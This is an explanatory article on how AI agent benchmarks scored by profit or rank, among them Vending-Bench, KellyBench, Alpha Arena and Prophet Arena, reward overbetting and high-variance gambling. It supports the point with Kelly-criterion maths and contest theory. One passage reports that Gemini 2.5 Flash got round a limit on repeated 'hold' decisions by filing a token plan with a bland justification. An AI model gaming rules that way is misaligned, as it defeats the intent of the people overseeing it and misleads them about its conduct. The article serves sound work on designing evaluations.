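# High-variance gambling in AI agent evaluations scored by profit or rank

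## How agents are scored by the money they make

Some evaluations score AI agents by how much money they make. An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop. At each step, software shows the model the current situation, the model chooses an action, and the software carries it out. In a profit-scored evaluation, the agent receives a starting balance and uses it to trade, bet or run a simulated business, often over hundreds of steps. The evaluator then scores the agent by how much money it has left. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine, and *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had them bet on a season of English football. Alpha Arena, the contest behind Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, gave them real dollars to trade cryptocurrency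 derivatives.

The people who build these tests are mostly unhappy with older, exam-like tests. Nof1 argues that exam questions soon end up in the training data, after which a high mark may show only that the model has memorised the answers. Grady and colleagues object that the usual tasks are well specified and don't change, while a football league or a market changes as the agent works. Money is also easy to check, since the final balance can be calculated from the recorded bets and match results, with no written answers to grade. Backlund and Petersson think an AI system's ability to acquire capital is also worth measuring for safety research, because many scenarios of dangerous AI depend on it.

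A recent example gives an idea of the detail. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoVend*, put one agent in charge of 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days, with 40,000 yuan to start. Each morning deliveries arrive and rent falls due. The agent reads a report, orders products (which take three days to come), sets prices, and sends staff to refill machines at 35 yuan a visit. When it closes the day, the simulator draws a random number of customers for each machine and settles the sales. The score is the agent's net assets on the last day:

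net assets = cash + (unit cost × unexpired units held), summed over all products.

Because stock counts at cost, buying it does not change the score. Only selling above cost raises the score, and rent, visits, fines and spoiled goods lower it. Other evaluators value stock differently. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a description of the successor to the original vending test, only the money balance at the end of the year counts, so unsold stock adds nothing to the final score.

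None of these scores has a fixed maximum. On an exam marked out of 100, one lucky result in five attempts can raise an agent's average by at most 20 points. A bankroll (the money an agent has available to stake) usually can't fall below zero, but the scoring rule doesn't limit how high it can rise. There may be a practical limit. Epoch AI reports that Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, estimates a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000 in the simulated year. But that is a guess about good play in one simulator, and a market with high odds or borrowed money allows much more extreme outcomes than a vending machine does.

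### Runs, averages and places

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at the task, differing from the agent's other attempts only by chance. Researchers also call it a seed, after the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. The sources of chance vary between evaluations. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times in one frozen world with the same random seed, so the differences between runs come from randomness in the model's decisions and from the customer draws that those decisions bring about. The five KellyBench runs are not fully independent because they replay the same season with the same results, and a strategy that happens to suit that season benefits in every run. Alpha Arena's first season was a single live run.

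Evaluations include few runs because each one takes a lot of money or time. Grady and colleagues estimate that one KellyBench run with a model of GPT-5.4's level costs about $2,000. Most of Backlund and Petersson's runs took five to ten hours of computing. Live markets also can't be sped up. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that public AI trading arenas tend to run only for short periods, and cites the blogger Jim Moran, who thinks most of these experiments are still too short and too noisy for firm conclusions.

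Once the runs are in, the evaluator has to turn several final balances into one score. The commonest choice is the mean-profit score: the average profit, or average final balance, of an agent over its runs. If the agent starts each of *n* runs with W₀ and finishes them with W₁, W₂, …, Wₙ, then

mean profit = (W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ)/n − W₀.

When all agents start with the same sum, average profit and average balance put them in the same order. The leaderboard on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* page ranks models by their average over five runs, with a plus-or-minus figure beside each average. The order depends only on the averages, which don't show how much an agent's results vary between runs. In the AutoVend results, the standard deviation of final assets (the typical distance of a run from the average) was 46% of the mean for Kimi K3. It was around 11% for both GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5,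 although GPT-6.1 Sol finished with three times as much money as Claude Sonnet 5.5.

A rank score depends only on an agent's place among the contestants, and in the winner-take-all case only first place counts. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) uses both profit and rank scores. Each of the three models ran the business alone six times and was scored by its average balance. All three then competed in four games at a shared location and were scored by the number of games they won. The balances over those games were $10,530, $8,094 and $7,930. A rank score reduces these to first, second and third, so the $2,436 gap between first and second counts the same as the $164 gap between second and third.

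The two types overlap in practice. An evaluator may compute careful averages and publish them as a sorted table, and readers may remember only who came first. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, a news report on Alpha Arena, ranked the final balances from first to last and named a winner. A developer who gains publicity from first place and nothing from second is in a winner-take-all contest, whatever formula the evaluator used.

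### Edge, stake and ruin

Two quite different abilities go into a final balance, and a single figure mixes them. One is finding good bets. The edge of a bet is the expected profit per unit staked, before any choice of stake size. Take an even-money bet, where the winner gains as much as the loser would have lost, and suppose the agent wins it 55% of the time. Its edge is

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.10,

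or ten cents per dollar staked. A fair bet has an edge of zero. Real bets tend to start below that, because someone takes a cut: the odds in KellyBench include a bookmaker's margin of about 5.3%, so an agent with no special insight should expect to lose roughly five cents of every dollar it stakes.

The other ability is deciding how much to stake, which an agent can get wrong even when it has a good edge. Grady and colleagues point out that a forecaster can be more accurate than the public on average and still go broke if it misjudges its edge on some of its bets.

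Leverage lets an agent hold positions larger than its own capital, which multiplies both gains and losses. In one trade that Nof1 published in full, Claude had an account worth about $10,260 and bought a bitcoin position worth about $67,000. At that size, a 1% move in the price of bitcoin adds or removes about 6.5% of the account.

Ruin is the loss of the whole bankroll. An agent that has lost half its money can still recover by doubling what remains, although this is hard, but an agent that has lost everything cannot recover because it has no money left to bet. Business simulations need a rule for the equivalent event. Backlund and Petersson end a run early if the agent fails to pay its $2 daily fee for ten days in a row.

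### Gambling on purpose and winning by selection

When an agent that stakes far too much tops a leaderboard, people often ask, reasonably, whether it was gaming the test. That is easy to confuse with the separate question of whether gamblers rise to the top under this score even when none of them means to exploit it.

Exploitation is intended when an agent gambles in order to game the score, meaning that it would have staked less under a different scoring rule. An investigator can look for this by reading the agent's reasoning, or by changing the scoring rule in the instructions and watching whether the stakes change. There is a recorded case of a model deliberately gaming a rule, though not a scoring rule. In a trial version of Alpha Arena, Nof1 allowed Gemini 2.5 Flash no more than three "hold" decisions in a row. The model's private reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold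 a fourth time. It then filed a new trading plan with a bland justification and went straight back to holding.

A score can reward risk-taking by selection even if no agent is trying to climb the ranking. Agents only need to differ in how much risk they take, and the score must lift some of the risk-takers above better agents. Nof1 gave every model the same instructions and the same goal, to maximise profit, and found that Qwen 3 consistently took the largest positions, often several times those of GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Qwen 3 may have been responding to the ranking, but a habit of betting big would produce the same pattern. Some of the risk also came from Nof1, which introduced leverage and rewrote the instructions to encourage fewer, larger positions because early trial runs had lost so much to trading fees.

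An agent can also place a huge bet by accident. Grady and colleagues looked through the transcripts of their betting agents and saw no sign of reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways its designers did not intend. Still, one run of Kimi K2.5 ended with 98% of its remaining bankroll on a single match, Burnley against Luton. The agent had written a correct function for calculating prudent stakes but never managed to call it because it kept formatting its commands wrongly. If the bet had won, the winnings would have counted towards Kimi K2.5's average like any others.

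Intention is also hard to determine because the instructions are ambiguous. Shi and colleagues tell their agents to maximise net assets at the end of the run. Final net assets depend partly on chance, so "maximise" could mean raising their average over many imagined runs, raising the result of a typical run, or raising the chance of finishing ahead of everybody else. These aims can require bets of different sizes. An agent that takes the instruction to mean the highest average, and bets accordingly, is arguably following it.

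Evaluators may be able to stop an agent from gaming the score by telling it not to exploit the test and having someone read the transcripts. Neither measure helps against selection, which depends only on the agents' betting habits and how the score is calculated. A developer who keeps whichever version of a model scored highest, or who trains a model directly on the final balance, will also pass on the betting habits that produced the score to later models, even if nobody intends to create a model that gambles.

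### Four agents

Selection works through arithmetic, so four hypothetical agents with fixed habits are enough to study it. They start with the same bankroll and have no information about how the evaluator will score them, so their final ranks depend on the scoring method and luck.

| Agent | Bet | Edge | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Even money, wins 55% of the time | 10% | 10% of the current bankroll, every time |
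| Leveraged | Even money, wins 55% of the time | 10% | 50% of the current bankroll, every time |
| Lottery | Pays twenty times the stake with probability 5% | None | The whole bankroll, once |
| Doubling | Even money, wins 50% of the time | None | A small first stake, doubled after each loss |

With a $1,000 bankroll, the steady agent stakes $100 on its first bet, then $110 if it won or $90 if it lost, and so on to the end of the run. The leveraged agent stakes $500, then $750 or $250. It is called leveraged because its gains and losses are those of the steady agent's bet at five times leverage, though it doesn't borrow any money.

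The lottery agent bets once and stops, ending the run with either $20,000 or nothing. The payment of twenty times the stake includes the stake itself, so the expected final balance is 0.05 × $20,000 = $1,000. The agent began with that amount, so the bet is fair. The doubling agent also makes fair bets, but many of them. If its first stake is $10 and it loses its first three bets, it has staked $10, $20 and $40 and is $70 down. It then stakes $80. A win leaves it $10 ahead, and it goes back to a $10 stake. It continues until the run ends or it can't cover the next stake.

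A sensible evaluation should put the steady agent first. The lottery and doubling agents have no information about their bets that the odds don't already reflect, so any profit they make is luck. The leveraged agent is a less clear case, because it is exactly as good at finding bets as the steady agent and differs only in its stake. The steady agent stakes 10% of its wealth, which is the Kelly stake for this bet, the fraction that makes a bankroll grow fastest over a long series of bets. Ranking it above the leveraged agent assumes that the evaluator wants to know which agent to trust with one bankroll for a long time. An evaluator with thousands of small, separate bankrolls to hand out might reasonably rank the agents differently.

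Given that preference, scores can be compared by how reliably they put the steady agent first. Reliability here means the share of repeated evaluations, each with the same agents and the same number of runs, in which the steady agent ranks first. A score that would give the right order after unlimited runs might still give the wrong one most of the time after five. The number of runs must also be affordable. Grady and colleagues report a cost of roughly $2,000 a run, so an evaluation that needed 500 runs to rank the agents correctly would cost about $1 million per model.

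## Why average profit favours the largest bet

Suppose an agent stakes a fraction f of its wealth on a bet that it wins with probability p. The net odds r are the profit per dollar staked if the bet wins, so r = 1 for an even-money bet. A win multiplies the agent's wealth by 1 + fr, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Weighting the two by their probabilities gives

expected factor = p(1 + fr) + (1 − p)(1 − f) = 1 + f × (rp − (1 − p)).

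The expression in the last bracket is the edge. After n independent bets of this kind, expected final wealth is the starting wealth times (1 + f × edge)ⁿ. If the edge is positive, expected wealth rises with f until f = 1, and beyond that if the agent can borrow. So to get the highest expected mean-profit score, an agent should stake its whole bankroll on every bet with a positive edge, however small.

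Making the largest bet is terrible advice for anybody with a single bankroll. The table below shows results over 100 even-money bets, each with a 55% chance of winning, starting from $1,000. The typical result is the median, the middle result if the agent repeated the run many times.

| Stake per bet | Mean final balance | Typical final balance | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (steady agent) | $2,705 | $1,650 | 69% |
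| 20% | $7,245 | $986 | 46% |
| 50% (leveraged agent) | $131,501 | $0.14 | 4% |
| 100% | about $13.8 million | $0 | about 1 in 10²⁶ |

The steady agent's mean is about 2.7 times its starting balance, and its typical result is about 1.65 times. The leveraged agent's mean is about 131 times its starting balance, but its typical result is about 0.0001 times. An agent that stakes everything on each bet has the highest mean, although it ends with nothing unless it wins 100 bets in a row.

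### Log growth and the Kelly stake

The typical result falls because gains and losses multiply. If the leveraged agent wins one bet and loses the next, it has 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of what it started with, even though it won half of its bets. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. The log growth of a stake is the average logarithm of the factor by which wealth changes per bet:

g(f) = p ln(1 + fr) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

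Over a long run, the share of bets won is close to p, so typical final wealth is roughly the starting wealth times e^(n × g). For the steady agent, g is about 0.0050, so 100 bets multiply typical wealth by about e^0.50, or 1.65. For the leveraged agent, g is about −0.089, so 100 bets multiply it by about e^−8.9.

To find the stake with the highest log growth, set the derivative of g to zero:

pr/(1 + fr) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0.

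Multiplying out gives pr(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + fr). Collecting the terms in f leaves rf = rp − (1 − p), and therefore

f = (rp − (1 − p))/r.

This is the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who published the idea in 1956. It equals the edge divided by the net odds. With p = 0.55 and r = 1, it is 0.10, the steady agent's stake. If the edge is negative, the formula gives a negative number and the agent shouldn't bet. Grady and colleagues give the same formula in their account of KellyBench and reward agents by the change in log wealth.

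Staking more than Kelly still raises the mean but lowers the typical result. At roughly twice the Kelly stake, log growth is back to zero, as the 20% row of the table shows. *Large deviations and portfolio optimization* gives an investment example in which, above a stake of 9%, the typical investor almost surely loses money while a few very rare winners keep the average growing. It adds that the average is useful to a bank, which has many investors, rather than to a single investor. *Optimal leverage from non-ergodicity* (2009) points out that maximising the growth of the average and maximising the growth one investor sees over time are the same problem only when returns are certain.

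The Kelly stake has its own weakness, because the formula needs the true probability and an agent only has an estimate. In *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026) simulated several staking strategies on 94,453 forecasts by AI models. A prediction market sells contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. For five leading models, they report the return of their preferred strategy, which stakes more the further a forecast is from the market price, and the gap between that strategy and full Kelly staking. Subtracting the gap from the return implies that full Kelly lost essentially the whole budget for four of the models and gained about 1,250% for the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol, with a very wide confidence interval.

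Averaged over the five models, Kelly staking returned about +169%, against about +24% for the preferred strategy. Ranking by mean profit therefore puts Kelly staking first, even though it wiped out four of the five accounts. The accounts belonged to five different models, but the arithmetic would be the same for five runs of one agent. Gu and colleagues say the losses occurred because Kelly staking is very sensitive to badly estimated probabilities. The racing gambler Bill Benter, whom Grady and colleagues cite, dealt with this problem by staking only a fraction of the Kelly amount.

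### Why five runs rarely show the mean

The leveraged agent usually loses to the steady agent on a leaderboard that averages balances over five runs of 100 bets, even though its expected balance is almost 50 times the steady agent's. The leveraged agent's typical five-run average is about $20.

About half of the $131,501 mean comes from runs in which the agent wins at least 79 of its 100 bets, which happens about once in two million runs. An evaluator who does five runs will almost certainly see none of these. The agent's five-run average reaches the true mean in about 1.5% of evaluations and beats the steady agent's five-run average in about 9%.

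Peters and Klein (2012) studied this effect in *Ergodicity breaking in geometric Brownian motion*, using a standard model of wealth that changes by random percentages. In their example, the true mean grows at 5% per unit of time, while a typical single path shrinks at 5%. They simulated averages over groups of 1 to 1,024 paths. The averages of larger groups stayed close to the true mean for longer, but each doubling of the group size added only about 2.7 units of time. They also proved that the average over any finite number of paths eventually grows or shrinks at the rate of a typical single path. To keep the average close to the true mean, an evaluator needs exponentially more runs as each run gets longer.

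*The sum of log-normal variates in geometric Brownian motion* (2018) estimates that an average over N runs stops following the true mean after roughly (ln N)/σ² steps, where σ² is the variance of the logarithm of the growth factor per step. After that, the largest run dominates the average. With five runs, this happens after about 160 bets for the steady agent and about five for the leveraged agent.

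The length of the evaluation therefore matters a lot. In a contest of five bets, the leveraged agent has a mean of $1,276 and the steady agent a mean of $1,051, and five runs are enough to give some idea of both. Here a mean-profit score can favour the bigger bettor, even though its typical run ends at $844. In a long evaluation, the heavy bettor's average is usually very poor, but very occasionally it is so large that no careful agent could match it. An agent that maximises its expected score would still bet heavily, even though it would nearly always score badly.

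### Bets without an edge

So far we have assumed that the agent has an edge. If the bet is fair, the expected factor is 1 at every stake, so staking nothing and staking everything have the same expected score. If there are costs, every dollar staked lowers the expected score. Grady and colleagues require at least one bet on every matchday but allow bets of a penny. One GPT-5.4 run switched to penny bets after concluding that it could not beat the bookmakers, which is the right response to a mean-profit score when the agent has no edge.

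In expectation, average profit rewards overbetting by agents that have an edge, or believe they have one, rather than gambling as such. But gambling without any edge does raise the expected score in two situations.

Average profit can favour the largest bet when something cuts off the losses. Suppose the evaluator records every losing run as a profit of zero. A fair even-money bet of $1,000 then scores +$1,000 half the time and zero otherwise, for an expected score of $500. A $100 bet has an expected score of $50, so the expected score grows with the stake. This holds even for a bet that loses money on average. With a 47.5% chance of winning at even money, the expected score on $1,000 is $475. An evaluator who throws out bankrupt runs as technical failures unintentionally creates a similar floor.

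Forgiving an agent's debts also subsidises large bets. Suppose an agent with $1,000 borrows enough to hold a $10,000 position in an asset that is equally likely to rise or fall by 20%, so it gains or loses $2,000. If the account closes at zero after a loss and the remaining $1,000 of debt isn't counted, the expected profit is half of $2,000 minus half of $1,000, or $500, even though the bet is fair. With a $5,000 position, the agent could lose only its own $1,000, and the subsidy would disappear. An agent that loses all its money but leaves no unpaid debt gets no such subsidy, because its score includes the full loss.

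Average profit also favours the largest bet in a rising market. An agent that holds an asset with a positive expected return can expect a profit without any skill in choosing it, and five times leverage makes that expected profit about five times larger, before borrowing costs. A comparison of average profits therefore needs some measure of each agent's market exposure.

### Prophet Arena

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark run by researchers at the University of Chicago. It scores forecasts partly by the money they would have made. Each model receives the same news reports and prices for an event on Kalshi, a prediction market, and gives a probability for each outcome. Prophet Arena then converts these probabilities into bets using a fixed rule.

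Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, describes a family of such rules, which differ in how much risk the imaginary bettor tolerates. The default bettor is risk-neutral and maximises only expected profit, so for each event it bets a whole dollar on the outcome with the highest ratio of model probability to market price. The most cautious bettor divides the dollar between outcomes in proportion to the model's probabilities. The later paper applies the risk-neutral rule to each market separately, betting one dollar on either Yes or No. Its average return includes the stake, so a model breaks even at 1.

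The University of Chicago reports that OpenAI's o3-mini gave the football club Toronto FC a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price implied 11%. The ratio of the model's probability to the market's is 0.30/0.11, or about 2.7, for a Toronto win and 0.70/0.89, or about 0.8, for any other result. The default rule therefore stakes the whole dollar on Toronto, even though o3-mini put the chance of losing that bet at 70%.

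Toronto won. At 11 cents a contract, one dollar buys about 9.09 contracts, so the bet returned about $9.09, enough to recover its own dollar and offset the complete loss of eight others, with nine cents left over. The net odds were 8.09, so if o3-mini's 30% had been right, the Kelly stake would have been (8.09 × 0.30 − 0.70)/8.09, or about 21 cents. Li's cautious bettor gets the same result by putting 30 cents on Toronto and 70 cents against. It ends with $2.73 if Toronto wins and $0.79 if it doesn't, the same as if it had staked the 21 cents on Toronto and kept the rest.

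Because Prophet Arena gives each bet a fresh dollar, a model can't go bankrupt or let its winnings compound. But a model that overrates unlikely outcomes still has more variable results. A fair one-dollar bet at a price of 11 cents has a standard deviation of about $2.84, compared with $1 for a bet at 50 cents. Over a small number of events, one win like Toronto's can decide which model ranks first. Around the launch, eWeek's *Can AI Predict the Future?* reported that o3-mini was ahead on returns. In the paper's later results, which cover 1,367 events, it was 12th out of 24.

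The paper also ranks the models by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true belief. One bad forecast can add at most 1 to the total before averaging, and there is no jackpot. The two rankings differ a lot (the ranks include a market baseline that forecasts the market's own prices, and the ± figures are 95% confidence intervals):

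| Forecaster | Brier score | Brier rank | Average return | Return rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (High) | 0.184 ± 0.006 | 1 | 0.943 ± 0.042 | 6 |
| Market baseline | 0.187 ± 0.006 | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.043 | 10 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 ± 0.005 | 6 | 0.864 ± 0.052 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 ± 0.018 | 10 | 0.982 ± 0.093 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 ± 0.007 | 16 | 0.970 ± 0.104 | 2 |

No model's average return reaches 1, so even the leader loses money. Claude Opus 4.1's interval runs from about 0.89 to 1.08 and overlaps with those of most other models, including that of Grok-4, which ranks 20 places lower. The five models with the highest returns also have five of the seven widest intervals in the table. We would expect this pattern if large, rare payouts had lifted some models to the top, but a model that forecast fewer events would also have a wide interval.

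Luck may not explain the whole difference. Yang and colleagues give an example in which the true probability is 60% and the market price is 50 cents. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, so it has the better expected Brier score. But a forecaster who says 45% buys No and loses ten cents per contract on average, while one who says 90% buys Yes and gains ten cents. Return measures whether a model is on the right side of the price, which is a real skill but differs from accuracy. The intervals are too wide to show how much of Claude Opus 4.1's lead comes from that skill.

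In an appendix, Yang and colleagues try to correct for variability with the Sharpe ratio, which here is the average profit per bet divided by the standard deviation of the payoffs. The order changes again, with o3 first and Claude Opus 4.1 down to 14th, and every ratio is negative. Negative Sharpe ratios are hard to interpret because, for the same average loss, more risk raises the ratio. If two models each lose five cents per dollar with standard deviations of $1 and $3, their ratios are −0.05 and about −0.017, so the riskier model ranks higher. Gu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier paper, left the ratio out of their offline comparison and called it "uninformative" when most models lose money.

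### Caps on stakes and leverage

An evaluator who wants to keep profit as the score can change the account's rules, most simply by capping the stake. If no bet may exceed 10% of the current bankroll, the leveraged agent has to bet exactly like the steady agent, and the lottery agent can no longer risk everything at once.

Under a cap, agents still have an incentive to bet the maximum allowed, and no single cap suits every bet. An agent that wins even-money bets 51% of the time has a Kelly stake of 2%. If it bets the 10% cap each time, its mean bankroll after 100 bets is 1.22 times its starting bankroll, but its typical bankroll is only 0.74 times, so the score still favours overbetting. For an agent that wins 70% of the time, the Kelly stake is 40%, so the same cap is too low and reduces its log growth from about 0.082 to 0.035 per bet.

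A cap on stakes hides skill at choosing them, because if every agent bets the maximum, an agent that can tell a strong edge from a weak one gets no credit for it. A fixed stake of one dollar, as in Prophet Arena, removes that skill from the score altogether. Choosing stakes well can be worth a lot of money. Gu and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's forecasts returned about 39% under their preferred strategy, but about 0% under a strategy that staked less the more the model disagreed with the market.

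Caps on bet size also hide agents' failures. In 7 of the 25 KellyBench runs, Grady and colleagues found that the agent wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when placing bets. A 10% cap would have stopped Kimi K2.5's enormous bet on Burnley against Luton. The final balance would have been more sensible, but there would have been less evidence that the agent couldn't control its stakes. Recording the bets that the cap rejects would keep that evidence.

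A cap on leverage limits the damage from large borrowed positions and removes most of the advantage of borrowing to buy a rising market, but it can also hide skill at hedging. A trader who finds two nearly identical assets at slightly different prices may buy the cheaper one and bet against the more expensive one. The profit per dollar is tiny, so the positions have to be large compared with the trader's capital, but the risk is small because the two positions mostly cancel out. A cap on total position size restricts this trader as much as a gambler who puts the same amount on one bet. A cap on possible loss would be fairer to the hedger, but the evaluator would need a reliable model of how the two prices move together.

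Counting debts in full hides much less of an agent's losses. In the earlier example of the $10,000 position, the evaluator would record a final balance of −$1,000 after a 20% fall, and the expected profit would return to zero. For the same reason, the evaluator must keep every bankrupt run in the average. An agent without an edge then can't raise its expected score by gambling, but an agent with an edge can still do so by betting more, so the evaluator also needs the caps.

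## Why ranking favours variance over skill

When agents are scored by rank, fair bets can lift an agent without an edge from last place to first, because the size of its losses does not affect its score if the bets fail. The same bets gain it nothing in expectation under a mean-profit score, provided that its losses count in full.

### Overtaking a certain profit

Suppose a contestant with no skill has $1,000 and wants to finish with a times that amount. Fair bets keep its expected final balance at $1,000. If it reaches the target with probability P and can't end below zero, then P × a × $1,000 can be at most $1,000. Therefore

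P ≤ 1/a.

Any plan that always ends with either the target or nothing attains this bound. The simplest is a single bet that pays a times the stake with probability 1/a. A contestant that can find only even-money bets can use bold play, staking just enough to reach the target, or everything if that isn't enough. To turn $1,000 into $1,100, it first stakes $100. If it keeps losing, it stakes $200 of the remaining $900, then $400 of the remaining $700, then its last $300. It continues until it has $1,100 or nothing, reaching $1,100 with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%.

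Suppose a skilled rival makes a guaranteed profit of 10%. The unskilled contestant can finish ahead about 91% of the time by aiming for slightly more than $1,100. Against two such gamblers whose bets are independent, the rival comes first only if both fail, which happens with probability (1/11)², or about 0.8%.

This calculation assumes that the gamblers know the balance they have to beat, pay no costs and can bet any amount. Costs make little difference when the target is so close. If a gambler wins each even-money bet only 47.5% of the time, losing an average of five cents per dollar staked, bold play still reaches $1,100 about 89% of the time. If stakes are capped, the gambler needs more bets, but in a long run it can still get close to the same chance with small fair bets. The rival benefits more when both gamblers back the same outcomes, because they then fail together and the rival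 comes first about 9% of the time.

### When nobody knows the target

In most contests, agents don't know their rivals' final scores. *Gambling in Contests* (Seel and Strack, 2012) analyses this case, using casino tournaments as an example. Players buy equal stacks of chips and gamble separately, and whoever ends with the most chips wins the prize.

In the model, each of n players starts with one unit of wealth, which then follows a random path, roughly like the result of many tiny bets. A player can stop at any time and must stop at zero. Players cannot see each other's wealth. The player who stops at the highest value wins, and the others get nothing. Seel and Strack look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

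Everyone stopping immediately can't be an equilibrium when the bets are fair. If everyone else keeps their one unit, a player can gamble until it has either 1.01 units or nothing, which wins about 99% of the time. More generally, no player can have a predictable final balance, because a rival could aim just above it, so the players have to randomise.

In equilibrium, a player with wealth x must be indifferent between stopping and making a small fair bet, at every x where players sometimes stop. The chance of winning the contest at x must then equal the average of the chances just above and just below x, so it rises in a straight line. It is zero at zero wealth, because a bankrupt player can't win, and 1/n at the starting wealth of one unit, because the n players are identical and any of them could stop immediately. The chance of winning with final wealth x is therefore x/n, which reaches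 certainty at x = n.

A player also wins with final wealth x only if all n − 1 rivals finish below x. If F(x) is the probability that one player finishes at or below x, then F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ = x/n, and

F(x) = (x/n)^(1/(n−1)) for x between 0 and n.

With two players, final wealth is equally likely to be any amount between zero and twice the starting amount. Seel and Strack show that a player can achieve this with fair bets by choosing a random number between 0 and 1 in advance and stopping once wealth has risen or fallen by that fraction of the starting amount.

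Larger fields lead to much more extreme results. The table below applies the formula to players who each start with $1,000.

| Players | Median final balance | Share finishing above $1,000 | Winner's average balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1,000 | 50% | $1,333 |
| 5 | $313 | 33% | $2,778 |
| 10 | $20 | 23% | $5,263 |
| 20 | $0.04 | 15% | $10,256 |

With ten players, none of whom has any skill, the winner multiplies its money by more than five on average, which would look impressive on a leaderboard.

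A player gains nothing by playing safe. Stopping immediately gives it a 1/n chance of winning, the same as the equilibrium strategy. No other strategy does better, because fair bets can't raise average wealth above one unit and a player who finishes with wealth x has at most an x/n chance of winning. But if several players stopped immediately, the others could gamble for slightly more and nearly always beat them.

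Skill raises the chance of finishing first by less than one might hope. Against nine players who follow the ten-player equilibrium, a contestant with a guaranteed 10% profit has x = 1.1 and wins 11% of the time, compared with 10% for a contestant with no profit. The steady agent from the earlier examples has a much larger advantage, with an average balance of $2,705 after 100 bets, but it still comes first only about 25% of the time.

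The players gamble even when every bet loses money on average. Seel and Strack find that expected losses are largest when the bets are only slightly unfavourable, because players stop early when the bets are very bad. Their equilibrium formula implies a maximum average loss of about 9% of starting wealth with two players and about 54% with ten. *Gambling in Contests* (Embrey, Seel and Reiss, 2022) lists later models in which players still take excessive risks, including some with several prizes and others in which players don't know each other's starting wealth.

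### How much gambling rank requires

These players have nothing useful to do except gamble. In *Game-Theoretic Optimal Portfolios* (Bell and Cover, 1988), two investors choose among the same assets, some of which may have a positive expected return. Each starts with one unit of capital and, before investing, can exchange it for a random amount that averages at most one unit.

Bell and Cover show that if both investors care only about finishing ahead, each should first exchange the starting capital for a random amount drawn uniformly between zero and twice that capital. Each should then invest that amount in the log-optimal portfolio, which has the highest log growth. For a single repeated bet, this means betting the Kelly stake every time.

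The reason is that any other portfolio is at best a fair bet relative to the log-optimal one. Take the even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, and suppose the steady and leveraged agents both bet on the same outcome. A win multiplies the ratio of the leveraged agent's balance to the steady agent's by 1.5/1.1, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5/0.9. On average the ratio changes by a factor of

0.55 × 1.5/1.1 + 0.45 × 0.5/0.9 = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1.

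Overbetting therefore gives the leveraged agent only a fair gamble on their relative wealth, and the opening exchange already provides one. After 100 bets on the same outcomes, the leveraged agent is ahead less than 2% of the time.

An agent ranked against one rival in the same market needs to gamble only once, at the start, and does not need to overbet afterwards. That gamble has a one-in-ten chance of losing at least 80% of the starting capital, and its average effect on the logarithm of wealth cancels about 61 bets' worth of the steady agent's growth. Bell and Cover also show that neither investor should gamble if the payoff is the ratio of their balances, so the opening gamble is needed because rank depends only on who is ahead.

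Bell and Cover's result does not hold for larger fields or for agents whose results are independent. In the ten-player example above, the steady agent can raise its chance of coming first from about 25% to about 29% by staking 15% of its bankroll instead of 10%. The assumption that competitors share a market fits Alpha Arena, where the models traded the same market, better than it fits separate runs of a vending simulation.

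### Contestants of unequal skill

Seel and Strack's main result assumes that contestants have equal opportunities, as does Bell and Cover's. Differences in skill can weaken the incentive to gamble, but they may have to be large.

Feng and Hobson (2016), in *Gambling in Contests with Random Initial Law*, study two players whose starting wealth is random. Each player knows its own wealth but only the probability distribution of its rival's. Starting wealth can represent the profit a skilled agent has made before deciding whether to gamble. If starting wealth always lies between $900 and $1,100 and averages $1,000, the players gamble until their final balances are spread evenly between zero and $2,000. A player who starts with $1,100 then wins only 55% of the time.

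But if the starting amounts are already spread evenly from zero to $2,000, nobody gambles in equilibrium, and the richer player always wins. The same is true whenever the starting amounts run upwards from zero and larger ones are never more common than smaller ones. A ranking can reveal skill then, because a player who gambled to move up would stand to lose as much as they gained. AI models of similar ability would be closer to the case where all players start with the same amount.

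A skilled contestant also has to put its profit at risk to keep its advantage. Seel and Strack solve a two-player contest in which both players know that one starts ahead. If the leader has $1,100 and the other player has $1,000, the leader wins about 54.5% of the time when both play optimally. If the leader keeps its $1,100 instead of gambling, its chance of winning falls to about 9%.

Hvide and Kristiansen (2000), in *Risk Taking in Selection Contests*, model how often a skilled contestant wins when contestants can choose between a safe method and a risky one. When both use the safe method, a skilled contestant always beats an unskilled one. The risky method gives either the best possible result or the worst, and skilled contestants get the best result more often.

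Suppose half of the potential contestants are skilled, and the risky method succeeds 20% of the time for unskilled contestants and 30% for skilled ones. With two contestants, an unskilled one plays safe. It has a 50% chance of meeting another unskilled contestant and wins half of those ties, so it wins 25% of the time, compared with 20% if it used the risky method. A skilled contestant therefore wins whenever at least one takes part, which happens 75% of the time.

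If a third contestant enters, an unskilled contestant who plays safe can win only if both rivals are also unskilled, and all three then tie. Its chance of winning falls to about 8%, so unskilled contestants switch to the risky method. The chance that a skilled contestant wins falls to 66.5%, even though a larger field is more likely to include one.

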